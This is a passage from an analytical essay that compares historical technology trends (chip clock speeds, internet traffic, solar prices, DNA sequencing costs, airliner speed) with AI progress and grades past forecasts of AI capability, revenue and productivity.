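Designers used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip, but this was only a partial replacement. A program that can share 90% of its work among cores runs 6.4 times as fast on 16 of them, and no number of cores could make it more than 10 times as fast, because the remaining 10% must run in sequence. Many researchers extrapolated this new trend too, and expected chips with hundreds or thousands of cores. General-purpose processors mostly fell short of that, since the last column of the table applies to them as well. Specialised chips did better. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying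 large grids of numbers, work that divides well among thousands of simple processing units, so graphics chips took over the job.

Parameter counts in language models have had a similar history to clock speeds. Everyone quoted them, they stopped growing after GPT-4, and developers found other ways to improve the product. Like multiple cores, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning shift some of the burden to the user, who pays for more computation with every answer. But while chip engineers could calculate how hot a 10 GHz processor would get, nobody has an equivalent formula for how capable a language model can become, so forecasters can't work out how close the models are to a limit.

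### Internet traffic never doubled every hundred days for long

Heat gave chip designers little choice. In telecommunications, companies could go on building for years after the growth they were building for had ended.

In *Growth of the Internet*, Coffman and Odlyzko (2001) estimated how much data crossed the main long-distance links of the American internet each December. Their figures up to 1994 come from a well-measured government network and are precise. The later figures are estimates, and the one for 2002 comes from Odlyzko's talk *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*.

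| Period | Traffic at start and end (terabytes a month) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 to 1994 | 1.0 to 16.3 | 12 months |
| 1994 to 1996 | 16.3 to 1,500 | under 4 months |
| 1996 to 2002 | 1,500 to between 80,000 and 140,000 | 11 to 12.5 months |

For two years, internet traffic doubled about every hundred days. Web browsers had made the internet usable by ordinary people, and service providers had begun charging a flat rate for access, so tens of millions of people went online for the first time. That influx could not be repeated, and by 1997 growth had returned to its earlier pace.

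The claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months persisted after that growth had ended. Dreazen, in *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, traced its first formal appearance to a 1997 paper that quoted Michael O'Dell, chief scientist of UUNet, a large internet carrier owned by WorldCom. The US Commerce Department repeated the claim in 1998, with WorldCom as its only source. In September 2000 UUNet's chief operating officer still told the Washington Post that usage had doubled every three months for five years. People familiar with the matter told Dreazen that UUNet routinely counted the capacity of its cables as traffic. WorldCom denied misleading anyone and said the figure referred to capacity.

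Odlyzko showed in *Internet growth* that simple arithmetic could have disproved the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. Traffic growing at that rate increases 16-fold in a year and almost 17 million-fold in six. Starting from the level measured in 1994, each of 500 million users would have had to average about 1.5 million bits a second around the clock by the end of 2000. Most of them had modems that could carry at most 28,000 bits a second, and they usually used them for less than an hour a day.

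O'Dell told an audience in May 2000 that UUNet's network grew tenfold every year, but his own slides showed sevenfold growth. Odlyzko calculated that if growth had been tenfold all along, UUNet's whole network in mid-1994 would have equalled a single 1.5-megabit line about 2,000 miles long, too short to cross the United States.

Companies nevertheless built for the faster rate. Odlyzko estimated that the amount of long-distance fibre in the United States grew fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, and that better equipment let each fibre carry about 100 times as much data by sending many colours of light at once. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

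Odlyzko blamed two mistakes by investors, who assumed the wrong growth rate for the internet and applied it to the entire network. At the end of 1997, the internet used only about 10% of long-distance bandwidth and was growing by 100% a year. Private corporate lines and similar data services used about 45% and grew by 40% a year, and telephone calls used another 45% and grew by 10%. At those rates, the total would grow 4.0-fold in four years, which matches Odlyzko's figure for actual growth. For demand to fill a 500-fold increase in capacity, internet traffic would have had to grow more than eightfold every year, doubling about every four months.

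Some investors thought that capacity would create its own demand. Jack Grubman, an influential analyst, compared bandwidth to an attic, which gets filled however big it is. Coffman and Odlyzko checked this idea against records from JANET, the British academic network, which doubled the capacity of its main transatlantic link in May 1998. JANET described brisk use of the new capacity in a press release, but daily traffic from the United States rose by less than a third.

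Prices then collapsed. In 1997 a line from New York to London carrying 155 million bits a second cost about $14 million up front, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Telecom's Fiber Pipe Dream* (2002). By 2002 it cost $350,000, a fortieth as much. Even if customers on that route had bought four times as much capacity, they would have paid a tenth of the original total. The network builders had spent $50 billion or more, much of it borrowed. Dreazen reported that only 2.7% of the installed American fibre was in use, while Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* put the figure for fibre in general at 5%. In *Remarks of Michael K. Powell* (2002), the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission put the damage at nearly 500,000 jobs, $2 trillion of market value and more than 60 bankruptcies.

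Internet traffic kept growing exponentially throughout the crash, doubling every year. Investors lost money because they had overestimated the growth rate. After four years, a quantity that doubles annually has grown 16-fold, while one that grows tenfold annually has grown 10,000-fold.

Language models resemble this case in worrying ways. METR's fastest estimate of the time horizon's doubling time, 89 days, comes from the shortest stretch of its data and follows a one-off change, the arrival of reasoning models. Companies that sell AI also have reason to repeat the fastest figure. Better algorithms could let AI companies serve their customers with fewer chips than they have ordered, just as better equipment multiplied the capacity of fibre already in the ground.

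METR and Epoch AI publish and revise their measurements, whereas the telecom industry relied on an unverified remark from one company. AI companies have also reported capacity shortages and rapidly growing revenue, while most of the new fibre never carried a paying customer's data. These differences make an error easier to notice, but they don't guarantee that the current rate will last until the next data centres open.

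### Solar forecasts kept expecting a slowdown

Solar power, by contrast, kept growing even though forecasters repeatedly expected its growth to stop. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body whose outlooks guide many energy investments, underestimated its growth for years.

The price of a solar module, the panel that turns light into electricity, fell from roughly $100 a watt in the mid-1970s to less than $0.40 by 2019, after inflation. The fall paused in the mid-2000s, when purified silicon was scarce, and then resumed. Over the whole period the price dropped by about a fifth each time cumulative production doubled, a pattern known as Swanson's law. It is a power law:

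P = a · x^(−0.32)

The price per watt is P = ax^(−0.32), where x is the total amount produced so far and a is a constant. Each doubling of x therefore cuts the price by about 20%. The formula doesn't include time, so the price falls exponentially over time only if cumulative production grows exponentially. Each price cut attracted more buyers, and their purchases paid for the next doubling.

The IEA's main scenarios left out most of this feedback. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, Koomey describes a chart by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares successive IEA projections with actual installations. Every year the agency raised its starting point to the latest figure but projected that annual installations would stay about level. According to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018), the 2018 outlook projected a fall to 90 gigawatts (GW) a year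 by 2035. In 2025 the agency expected nearly 600 GW to be installed that year.

The IEA's scenarios assumed only the policies governments had adopted or announced and were not meant as predictions, but many readers used them that way, and the same kind of error appears in the agency's forecasts. Carbon Brief's *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision* found that the agency raised its forecast for renewable growth by 76% between 2020 and 2022, partly because of new policies and an energy crisis that no one could have predicted from a cost curve. However, a study of all the agency's outlooks from 1993 to 2022, which pv magazine reported, found its projections of total energy demand largely accurate. Assuming that next year will look like this year works well for energy demand, which changes slowly, but badly for solar.

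The IEA's newer projections also show annual solar additions staying roughly flat. pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) gives a forecast of about 3,600 GW of new capacity between 2025 and 2030, or 600 GW a year. According to pv magazine, the agency's 2025 outlook had additions averaging 540 GW a year to 2035, and in a scenario limited to existing policies, the agency expected them to stall at around their 2024 level, largely because grids have trouble absorbing the power. The IEA has wrongly predicted a slowdown many times, but this time it has named a specific obstacle, and it may be right because solar can't outgrow the demand for electricity forever.

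Solar prices, like language-model loss, follow a power law that doesn't include time as a variable, but the exponents differ greatly. Ten times the cumulative production cuts the price of a panel by about 52%, while ten times the compute cuts a model's loss by 11% in Kaplan and colleagues' law. A watt is also the same product in every generation, so buyers benefit directly from a lower price. The closest equivalent in AI is the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability, such as the cost of a copy of GPT-2, which fell from an estimated $100,000 to $700. Progress at the frontier is different because each new model has to do something no earlier model could do.

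### DNA sequencing sped up, then slowed down

Solar panels became cheaper through decades of improvement to broadly the same product, while the cost of reading DNA fell fastest when laboratories replaced their method.

The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked what its sequencing centres spend to read one human genome. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which repackages the NHGRI data, shows the cost falling from about $95 million in September 2001 to around $500 in 2022. NHGRI's figures were about $7 million in October 2007 and $7,700 in January 2012.

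| Period | Cost per genome | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95 million to $7 million | about 19 months |
| October 2007 to January 2012 | $7 million to $7,700 | about 5 months |
| January 2012 to 2022 | $7,700 to about $500 | about 32 months |

Until 2007, the cost of sequencing DNA fell slightly faster than Moore's law would imply. According to the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), its centres then switched from Sanger sequencing to second-generation machines, and from January 2008 the cost suddenly began to fall far faster. A Sanger machine reads DNA fragments in a limited number of thin glass tubes. A second-generation machine reads millions of fragments at once on a single surface, so the cost of chemicals and labour is spread over much more data.

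No curve fitted to the data up to 2007 would have predicted how fast the cost of sequencing a genome then fell. Extending the earlier trend gives a cost of well over $1 million in January 2012, more than 150 times too high. Observers at the height of the fall were too optimistic. In 2010 Physics Today put the cost at less than $40,000, noted that it seemed to be dropping tenfold a year, and quoted a speaker who expected the $1,000 genome within a couple of years. If the cost had kept dropping tenfold a year, a genome would have cost about $4 by 2014. It cost thousands of dollars that year, and came close to $1,000 only after a new generation of high-volume machines arrived in the middle of the decade.

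The slowdown had no obvious physical cause. The easy savings from reading fragments in parallel were gone, and one company, Illumina, had come to dominate the market, so it was under less pressure to cut prices. Cheaper sequencing also mattered less. Sboner and colleagues (2011) divided the cost of a genome project into collecting samples, sequencing, managing the data and analysing it, and expected sequencing to become a small share. Halving the price of sequencing saves 40% of a project's cost when sequencing makes up 80% of the total, but only 5% when it makes up 10%.

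NHGRI's series leaves out some of those other costs. The change of method also made the data harder to compare, because the new machines produced shorter fragments, which are harder to assemble into a genome. NHGRI corrects for this in its cost per genome but not in its cost per unit of raw DNA sequence. Laboratories also had no single accepted standard at the time for the accuracy of the new machines. OpenAI's loss curve has a similar flaw, because the company changed its tokenizer partway through.

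Of the five cases, genome sequencing most resembles the record of language models after GPT-4. In both, a new method arrived and the measured rate of improvement roughly doubled or tripled. METR's original doubling time of seven months fell to about three or four after 2024. If language models followed the same course as sequencing, the faster rate would last about four years and then fall below the original one. One case is weak evidence for such a schedule, and there are differences between the two fields. Several companies are competing to release the best language model, whereas sequencing had one dominant supplier. AI research may also speed up further AI research, while cheaper genomes did little to help invent better sequencing machines.

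### Airliners could have gone faster

Airliners stopped getting faster in the 1960s, even though manufacturers knew how to build faster ones, and Britain, France and the Soviet Union built some.

| Aircraft | Entered service | Miles per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Ford Trimotor | 1926 | 100 |
| Douglas DC-3 | 1936 | 200 |
| Lockheed Constellation | 1946 | 320 |
| de Havilland Comet | 1952 | 460 |
| Boeing 707 | 1958 | 570 |
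| Boeing 747 | 1970 | 570 |
| Concorde | 1976 | 1,350 |
| Boeing 787 | 2011 | 560 |

Airliner speed doubled about every 13 years from the Trimotor to the 707. The growth was only roughly exponential, but it was steady enough to plan by. If it had continued, airliners would have reached 18,000 miles an hour by about 2022, faster than a satellite in low orbit.

In the 1960s the industry expected airliner speeds to double again soon. Boeing put the 747's cockpit above the main deck so that cargo could go in through the nose, because many people thought supersonic aircraft would take over passenger travel and leave the 747 to carry freight. By 1969, 26 airlines had reserved 122 places in line for Boeing's own supersonic airliner, designed to fly at about 1,800 miles an hour. Congress ended its funding in 1971. The Soviet supersonic airliner, the Tupolev Tu-144, carried passengers only in 1977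 and 1978. Only 14 of the Concordes built by Britain and France carried paying passengers, and the last retired in 2003.

The speed of sound at cruising height is about 660 miles an hour. As an aircraft approaches it, shock waves form over the wings and drag rises steeply, which is why ordinary airliners cruise at around 85% of that speed. Aircraft can fly faster than sound, but they need more thrust to do so. In level flight, the thrust needed equals the weight divided by the lift-to-drag ratio, which was about 17 for a 747 and about 7 for Concorde at full speed. Concorde therefore needed about 2.4 times as much thrust per tonne as a 747, and it also weighed about twice as much per passenger at take-off. Its engines were very efficient at high speed, which partly made up for this, but it still burned several times as much fuel per passenger.

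Noise shrank the market further. In 1964 the US government subjected Oklahoma City to about eight sonic booms a day for six months, and around a quarter of residents said they couldn't learn to live with them. In 1973 the government banned civil supersonic flight over land, which left mainly the ocean routes.

Passengers also saved less time than the speeds suggest. Concorde cut a flight from New York to London from about seven hours to three and a half. If travelling to and from the airports and waiting there takes another four hours, an aircraft 2.4 times as fast shortens the whole journey by only about a third, from 11 hours to seven and a half. Most passengers preferred a cheaper ticket. Manufacturers worked on cost instead, and the fuel a new airliner burns per passenger fell by almost half between the late 1960s and the mid-2010s, which a chart of speed doesn't show.

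Like Concorde, GPT-4.5 outperformed the standard model at a much higher price, and OpenAI soon stopped offering it to developers. But OpenAI's later models matched GPT-4.5's loss and then went well below it, while no later airliner has matched Concorde's speed. The value of greater speed is also limited, because a faster plane can't save more time than the flight already takes, whereas it is less clear where the value of a more capable model would stop increasing.

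### Why the five trends bent where they did

The table compares the cases on four points. For chips it refers to clock speed, since transistor counts never stopped growing.

| Trend | What limited it | Did another method take over? | Did people value the quantity measured? | Warnings before the bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | Physics: heat and leakage | Partly, with more cores and specialised chips | Partly; users wanted programs to finish sooner | Yes, from chip engineers |
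| Internet traffic | The surge of new users ended | No; growth returned to its old rate | No; companies needed revenue | Yes, in print by 1998 |
| Solar prices and installations | No lasting limit yet; grids may become one | Not needed so far | Mostly, though buyers also need power at night | Many, and wrong so far |
| DNA sequencing cost | Probably economics | Yes, in 2008 | Partly; doctors need an interpretation | Few |
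| Airliner speed | Physics made more speed too expensive | No; airlines pursued lower costs instead | Partly; passengers also cared about price | Yes, about drag, noise and cost |

Of the technologies that slowed, only clock speed ran into something close to a physical limit. The others slowed because money or demand ran out while further growth was still physically possible. Arguments about language models often focus on absolute limits, such as the lowest achievable loss or the amount of text in the world. If language models follow the same pattern, progress could slow well before it reaches any of these limits, because the next improvement costs more than customers will pay. That kind of slowdown is harder to date from technical data, but it should show up in prices and orders.

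New methods that replaced old ones did not reliably continue the earlier trend. Second-generation DNA sequencing outpaced it for four years. Extra processor cores increased total output but not clock speed, and supersonic flight doubled the speed of air travel but failed commercially. If a company says that reinforcement learning has taken over from pretraining, investors would still need to know whether it improves the same thing pretraining did, at what cost, and on how many kinds of work.

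The curves gave almost no warning before they bent. People who saw a bend coming knew how the technology worked. Chip engineers knew the voltage and the thickness of the insulation, and aircraft designers understood drag near the speed of sound. Laboratories could buy second-generation sequencing machines from about 2005, well before the machines affected NHGRI's cost figures. The slowdown in internet traffic was also easy to explain for anyone who asked why 1995 had been unusual. The IEA's flat projections for solar lacked this kind of support for many years. Koomey found them puzzling because the agency kept correcting the starting point without reconsidering the trend.

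We can judge warnings about AI by how precisely they identify a limit. The claim that growth can't last forever is true of all five trends, but it wouldn't have helped anyone predict when any of them would end. "The voltage can't fall below about 1 volt" is far more informative because it gives the quantity, the threshold and the distance left. The best warnings about language models fall between these two. Researchers can measure how much text and compute a training run needs, but they don't know how low the loss can go or how much another round of reinforcement learning will add.

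Good information may also fail to reach the people who need it. In October 1998, some two years before the crash, Coffman and Odlyzko (1998) published an estimate of about 100% growth a year in *The size and growth rate of the Internet*, but the estimate made little difference. In 2010 Odlyzko asked network engineers on a mailing list what they had believed at the time, and Young (2010) quoted his summary of their answers in a reply there. According to the summary, veterans at the large carriers had been sure by the late 1990s that UUNet's figure was false, because they could see the traffic between networks and heard from suppliers how much equipment UUNet was buying. They said nothing in public, partly out of loyalty to colleagues and partly because the myth helped them win budgets.

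Odlyzko had met the same attitude at AT&T. In late 2000 he persuaded the managers of its internet service that internet traffic was only doubling each year, not growing tenfold as they had been telling customers. AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold, so the company was gaining on its competitors. Many in the room seemed disappointed, because the belief that AT&T was falling behind had been a good argument for more money.

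AI developers had private data of the same kind. OpenAI disclosed the flat stretch in its pretraining loss only after the loss was falling steeply again. Investors who had known earlier and sold their shares would have missed the recovery.

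## How accurate have trend extrapolations been?

A group at the Santa Fe Institute tested how often extrapolation works by collecting every usable record of technology costs it could find and checking how simple forecasts would have performed on all of them. AI forecasts have a much shorter history, but enough of their target dates have passed for a first comparison.

### Six formulas and 62 technologies

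Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, gathered between 10 and 39 years of annual data on each of 62 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to industrial chemicals and beer. They measured progress by inflation-adjusted cost per unit. To test a forecasting formula, they chose a year, fitted the formula only to the data before it, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs that followed. They repeated this for every possible starting year.

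| Formula | What the cost depends on | How well it forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Wright's law | Total production so far | Best |
| Wright's law with a lag | Total production up to a year earlier | About as well as Wright's law |
| Moore's law, generalised | Time | Close behind, slightly worse at long range |
| Goddard | Production in the current year | Worse at short range |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Total and current production | Worse at long range |
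| Nordhaus | Total production and time | So erratic that it left the comparison |

Nordhaus's formula matched past data well but made large errors on new data. It had an extra adjustable number that partly fit noise. Choosing a curve for AI progress by how closely it matches existing data carries the same risk.

Wright's law and Moore's law did almost equally well because production grew roughly exponentially in nearly every case. If total production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by about 11% a year, and both laws give the same forecast. They disagree only when production stops growing, in which case Moore's law predicts that costs will keep falling at the old rate and Wright's law predicts a slowdown. Few of the 62 technologies had a large fall in production, so the data contain little evidence on which law would be right. A follow-up, *How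 well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when one law made a large error, the other usually made a similar error in the same direction.

The choice of technology mattered about ten times as much as the choice of formula. Errors also grew quickly as forecasts looked further ahead. Nagy and colleagues used data ending in 2009 to forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two either way. They forecast 2 cents for 2030, with a range from 0.4 to 11 cents.

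### How quickly the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how much error to expect when extrapolating a technology's cost. They treated the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with drift, which means it changes each year by a steady trend, called the drift, plus a random shock. Each shock permanently moves the starting point for the following years, so a forecaster should extend the trend from the latest cost, even if that cost lies off the old trend line.

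Their formula for the average squared error is

E[(error / K)²] = (m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

The error is measured in natural logarithms, K is the typical size of the yearly shocks, m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and τ is the number of years forecast ahead. The τ term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated trend, which repeats every year. This second term is the larger one when the forecast covers more years than the past record does (τ > m).

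Solar modules cost $0.82 a watt in 2013, and over the previous 33 years the price had fallen by about 10% a year, with K at 0.15. For a forecast ten years ahead, τ is 10 and m is 33, so the typical error is 0.15 × √[(32/30) × (10 + 100/33)], or 0.56. The forecast for 2023 is 30 cents. Since *e*^0.56 is 1.75, dividing and multiplying the forecast by 1.75 gives a range of 17 to 53 cents, with about a two-in-three chance that the price is within it.

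Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies. They made 6,391 forecasts, each from only six years of data and reaching up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Allowing for this widens the solar range to between 15 and 62 cents. With the same correction, they gave a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Their method puts the 2019 price at 45 cents, and the actual price was below 40.

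At horizons beyond 11 years, costs tended to fall somewhat more slowly than forecast, although the data there are thin. Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by an average of 57% a year, but K was 0.83 and the record covered only 13 years. The basic formula gives a typical error of a factor of 11 for a five-year sequencing forecast, compared with 1.45 for solar. Language models have also improved very quickly over a short record, so a five-year forecast for them should probably have error bars closer to those for sequencing than to those for solar.

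### The technologies without a record

These averages probably make extrapolation look more reliable than it is. Nagy and colleagues included a technology only if they had at least ten years of unbroken data on its cost and production. A product that failed after four years would rarely have qualified.

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen. The 13 included crude oil, petrol and maize, as well as nuclear power, whose cost had roughly doubled or tripled. This was reasonable because they wanted to study technologies that improve, but they used the whole record to choose them. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known whether nuclear power would get cheaper. Expert judgement would not necessarily have helped, since official and industry forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for decades.

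Farmer and Lafond found that removing various data sets hardly changed their results, but this test can't correct for technologies that nobody recorded, whose absence could make forecasts look too accurate. They also point out that many of their series mix prices with costs or ignore changes in quality, and cleaner data would probably have made the forecasts more accurate.

The same selection effect applies to language models. Researchers track them closely because they improved so much, and few people compile charts of AI methods that stalled after three years. A record of those methods would help anyone estimate how likely a promising trend is to stop.

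### Grading forecasts of continued progress

The simplest test for AI repeats the Santa Fe method. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the capability of the best models up to September 2024 and extended it by a year. The forecast was slightly too low. They had deliberately chosen a difficult date, just before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and every model that later advanced the frontier was a reasoning model. The simple extrapolation therefore had only a small error despite the shift to reasoning models, but a single one-year forecast is very little evidence.

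A forecaster could try to detect a change in the rate of progress and adjust the forecast. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method usually detected a doubling of the rate within two or three months. But when there was no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time.

In late 2025 they published a real forecast that capability would keep growing by 0.55 units a year, or about 13 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so the forecast implied a score of about 164 by September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 that month. This forecast was also slightly low, but by less than the uncertainty in the scores.

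METR's time horizons rose well above their original trend. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour in February 2025, it would have reached four hours in April 2026, but Claude Mythos Preview's was at least 16 hours. Some forecasters had at first expected even faster growth. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) describes arguments for very fast progress under which the horizon might have reached eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was only a little over two hours on the tasks METR then used, and the post concludes that AGI before 2029 had become substantially less likely. Models passed eight hours about six months later, on METR's newer tasks.

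A written scenario makes many claims, so its grade depends on how the grader counts them. The best-known early example is "What 2026 Looks Like", a 2021 blog post by the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judged that he had got nearly everything right. His mistakes included predicting that AI would beat humans at the strategy game Diplomacy in 2025, which happened in 2022, and expecting a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which had not happened. The post was a success, but people went back to it because it had done well, and nobody has graded all the forecasts that bloggers made in 2021.

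Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how AI could automate AI research during 2027 and soon afterwards far surpass people. Co-author Eli Lifland told AXRP's *50* (2026) that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing. Lifland's median for a superhuman programmer, one of the scenario's main milestones, was 2030.

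AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), where a score of 1 means that events moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall score was about 0.65. At that pace, something the scenario places 24 months after publication would take about 37 months. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories raised the score to 0.75, and the median prediction scored 0.84. Almost half of the individual predictions concerned computing power, which was growing roughly on schedule.

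A later update by the AI Futures Project raised the grade to between 0.7 and 0.9, partly because it dropped some old predictions, including mid-2025 benchmark scores. It also recorded a clear miss, because the scenario had China merging its AI companies' efforts into a national project and this had not happened. The project graded its own predictions, but it published the calculations in a spreadsheet that others can check.

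Their forecasts of what comes next have been less steady than their grades. In April 2026, Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* reported that the team had moved AGI back to between 2029 and 2032. The same month, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. If three months of news can shift a forecast by more than a year, the forecast's error must be at least that large.

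In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner projected that AGI was plausible by 2027, which is still a year away. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which its author wrote with substantial help from Claude, graded eight of his main predictions. Three were on track, two were open, two were too early to grade, and one was wrong. The wrong one was that freely downloadable models would fall behind. The best were only three to six months behind the leading commercial models.

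The scorecard rates Aschenbrenner's growth rate for effective compute as on track, citing an audit from June 2025. That may no longer be true for training compute alone. The AI Futures Project's best guess in early 2026, with very wide uncertainty, was that no leading company had completed a training run much larger than GPT-4.5's. If GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute, it matched Aschenbrenner's projection when it came out in February 2025, two years after GPT-4. A year without a larger run would leave training compute at about a third of what he projected. Capability kept rising anyway, so a forecaster could have predicted the models' progress correctly but misjudged what would cause it.

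Anthropic's forecast has the earliest deadline. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", defined as AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027, as quoted in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. In mathematics the forecast looks much better than sceptics expected. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. But the forecast covers most disciplines, not just mathematics, and the same newsletter calls AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing.

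### Grading forecasts of a plateau

Predictions that progress would stop are harder to grade because few included a number or a date. The most precise was Ge and colleagues' S-curve, which implied that METR's time horizon would level off at about five hours. Two months after publication, that ceiling was too low by a factor of at least three. Extrapolating METR's original seven-month doubling time led to a similar error, a factor of four, but over 14 months.

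After GPT-5 launched, Cal Newport asked, without firmly predicting it, whether AI might not get much better than this. Someone who answered yes would have expected the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to stay near 150, but it rose by 16 points in 13 months. On the AI Futures Project's scale, *AI 2027* overestimated progress by a factor of between 1.1 and 1.5. That scale can't grade a forecast of no progress, because doing so would mean dividing by zero. *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress*, a reply to the pessimism of that autumn, argued that AI had not hit a wall and that developers had other paths if it did, which so far has been a better forecast than no progress.

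*On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* makes a firmer prediction, which nobody can grade until 2030, but its argument can be tested sooner. It describes progress as slow and incremental, with one moderate improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and another from GPT-4 to o3-mini. On the index, the second improvement was about 15 points in 22 months. The best score then rose about 24 points in the 19 months to September 2026, nearly twice the pace. The trend the paper cites has therefore not held, though its prediction may still come true, since AGI could require something the index doesn't measure.

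Some predictions of problems with a particular model or method were right, including Gary Marcus's doubts about GPT-5 and Ilya Sutskever's remark that pretraining "as we know it" would end. They would have been wrong within months as forecasts for AI in general, because reinforcement learning was already raising scores.

Concrete forecasts are at a disadvantage when accuracy is compared, because their errors are easier to identify. *AI 2027* gave figures for revenue, benchmarks and computing power, so anyone can list its misses. Claims that AI is hitting a wall or that progress will continue are compatible with nearly any result if they don't name a measure.

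### Scores and money

Forecasters have made different mistakes about test scores and economic results, and sometimes the same people erred in opposite directions on the two. The first row of the table comes from a survey by the forecasting group Sage, whose participants predicted AI results for the end of 2025. The AI Futures Project reports how the survey's predictions and its own turned out.

| Forecast | Test scores | Money |
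|---|---|---|
| Sage survey, for end of 2025 | SWE-bench Verified: 88% predicted, 81% actual | AI companies' combined revenue: actual about twice the prediction |
| *AI 2027*, for 2025 | SWE-bench Verified by mid-year: 85% predicted, 74.5% actual | OpenAI's annualised revenue: $18 billion predicted, about $20 billion actual |
| *AI 2027*, date of a $500 billion valuation | – | June predicted, October actual |

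One survey participant was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. Writing on Planned Obsolescence, the participant noted that people are usually thought to make the opposite errors, underestimating test results and overestimating practical value.

Faulty tests may explain part of the shortfall on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI later audited the benchmark and found faulty tests affecting about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. A model that failed all of those problems could score at most 84%, below both forecasts. But this can't explain the whole gap in mid-2025, when the best score was ten points below that limit.

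On other tests, including MATH and MMLU, forecasters have usually guessed too low. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The coding forecasts of late 2024 and early 2025 are an exception.

Because AI revenue grows so fast, a forecast can miss by billions of dollars and still be only a few months early. *How did Leopold do?* (2026), an evaluation Jamie Harris had Claude carry out, called revenue Aschenbrenner's clearest miss. Aschenbrenner had projected $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the most generous figure that March was $60 billion. For revenue that more than triples every year, that gap is about five months of growth. By September, press reports put the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at about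 $135 billion a year, although OpenAI's share was unconfirmed. Aschenbrenner was at most a few months early if he meant the whole industry, but his essay's comparison with the big technology firms suggests he meant a single company, and none had reached $100 billion by then.

The grade for *AI 2027*'s financial predictions changed in the same way. In an exchange on Second Thoughts, one of the graders wrote that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario since the first grading.

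The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At that rate, a capability forecast that is off by 5 points, or about four months of progress, throws the revenue forecast off by a factor of 2.2. But the survey participants overestimated coding scores and underestimated revenue, so they must also have misjudged how much customers would pay for a given level of ability.

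Revenue is only a partial measure of economic effect. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by early 2026 American consumers were getting $172 billion a year of value from generative AI beyond what they paid, up from $112 billion the year before. Revenue missed much of that value because most of the tools were free or nearly free. According to the same report, the companies' computing costs had also risen sharply. Revenue forecasts don't show whether any of them is making a profit.

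Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity are even harder to grade, because researchers disagree about what the effect has been so far. *AI 2027* projects that AI will make AI software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced open-source programmers took longer when they were allowed to use early-2025 AI tools. A later METR study found that AI made programmers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this was too low because people who relied on AI were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made their coding 4 times as fast on average.

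These disagreements affect forecasts. In a simple model from the AI Futures Project, the gain from AI, meaning the speed-up minus 1, doubles every five months until programmers work 20 times as fast. The project assumes that a company could do without human programmers at about that point. If today's speed-up is twofold, as Kokotajlo estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 21 months. It takes 33 months if today's speed-up is 1.2-fold, and 44 months if it is 1.04-fold.

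The project also forecasts the same milestone by extrapolating METR's time horizons and company revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen values that supported their existing views. The methods also share an assumption about how fast the underlying models will improve, so if that improvement slowed, all three forecasts would be too early. Forecasts from Wright's law and Moore's law similarly tended to be wrong at the same time.

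## What has to keep growing for the trend to continue?

Language models improve because companies keep increasing what they put into them. The main inputs can be written as a product:

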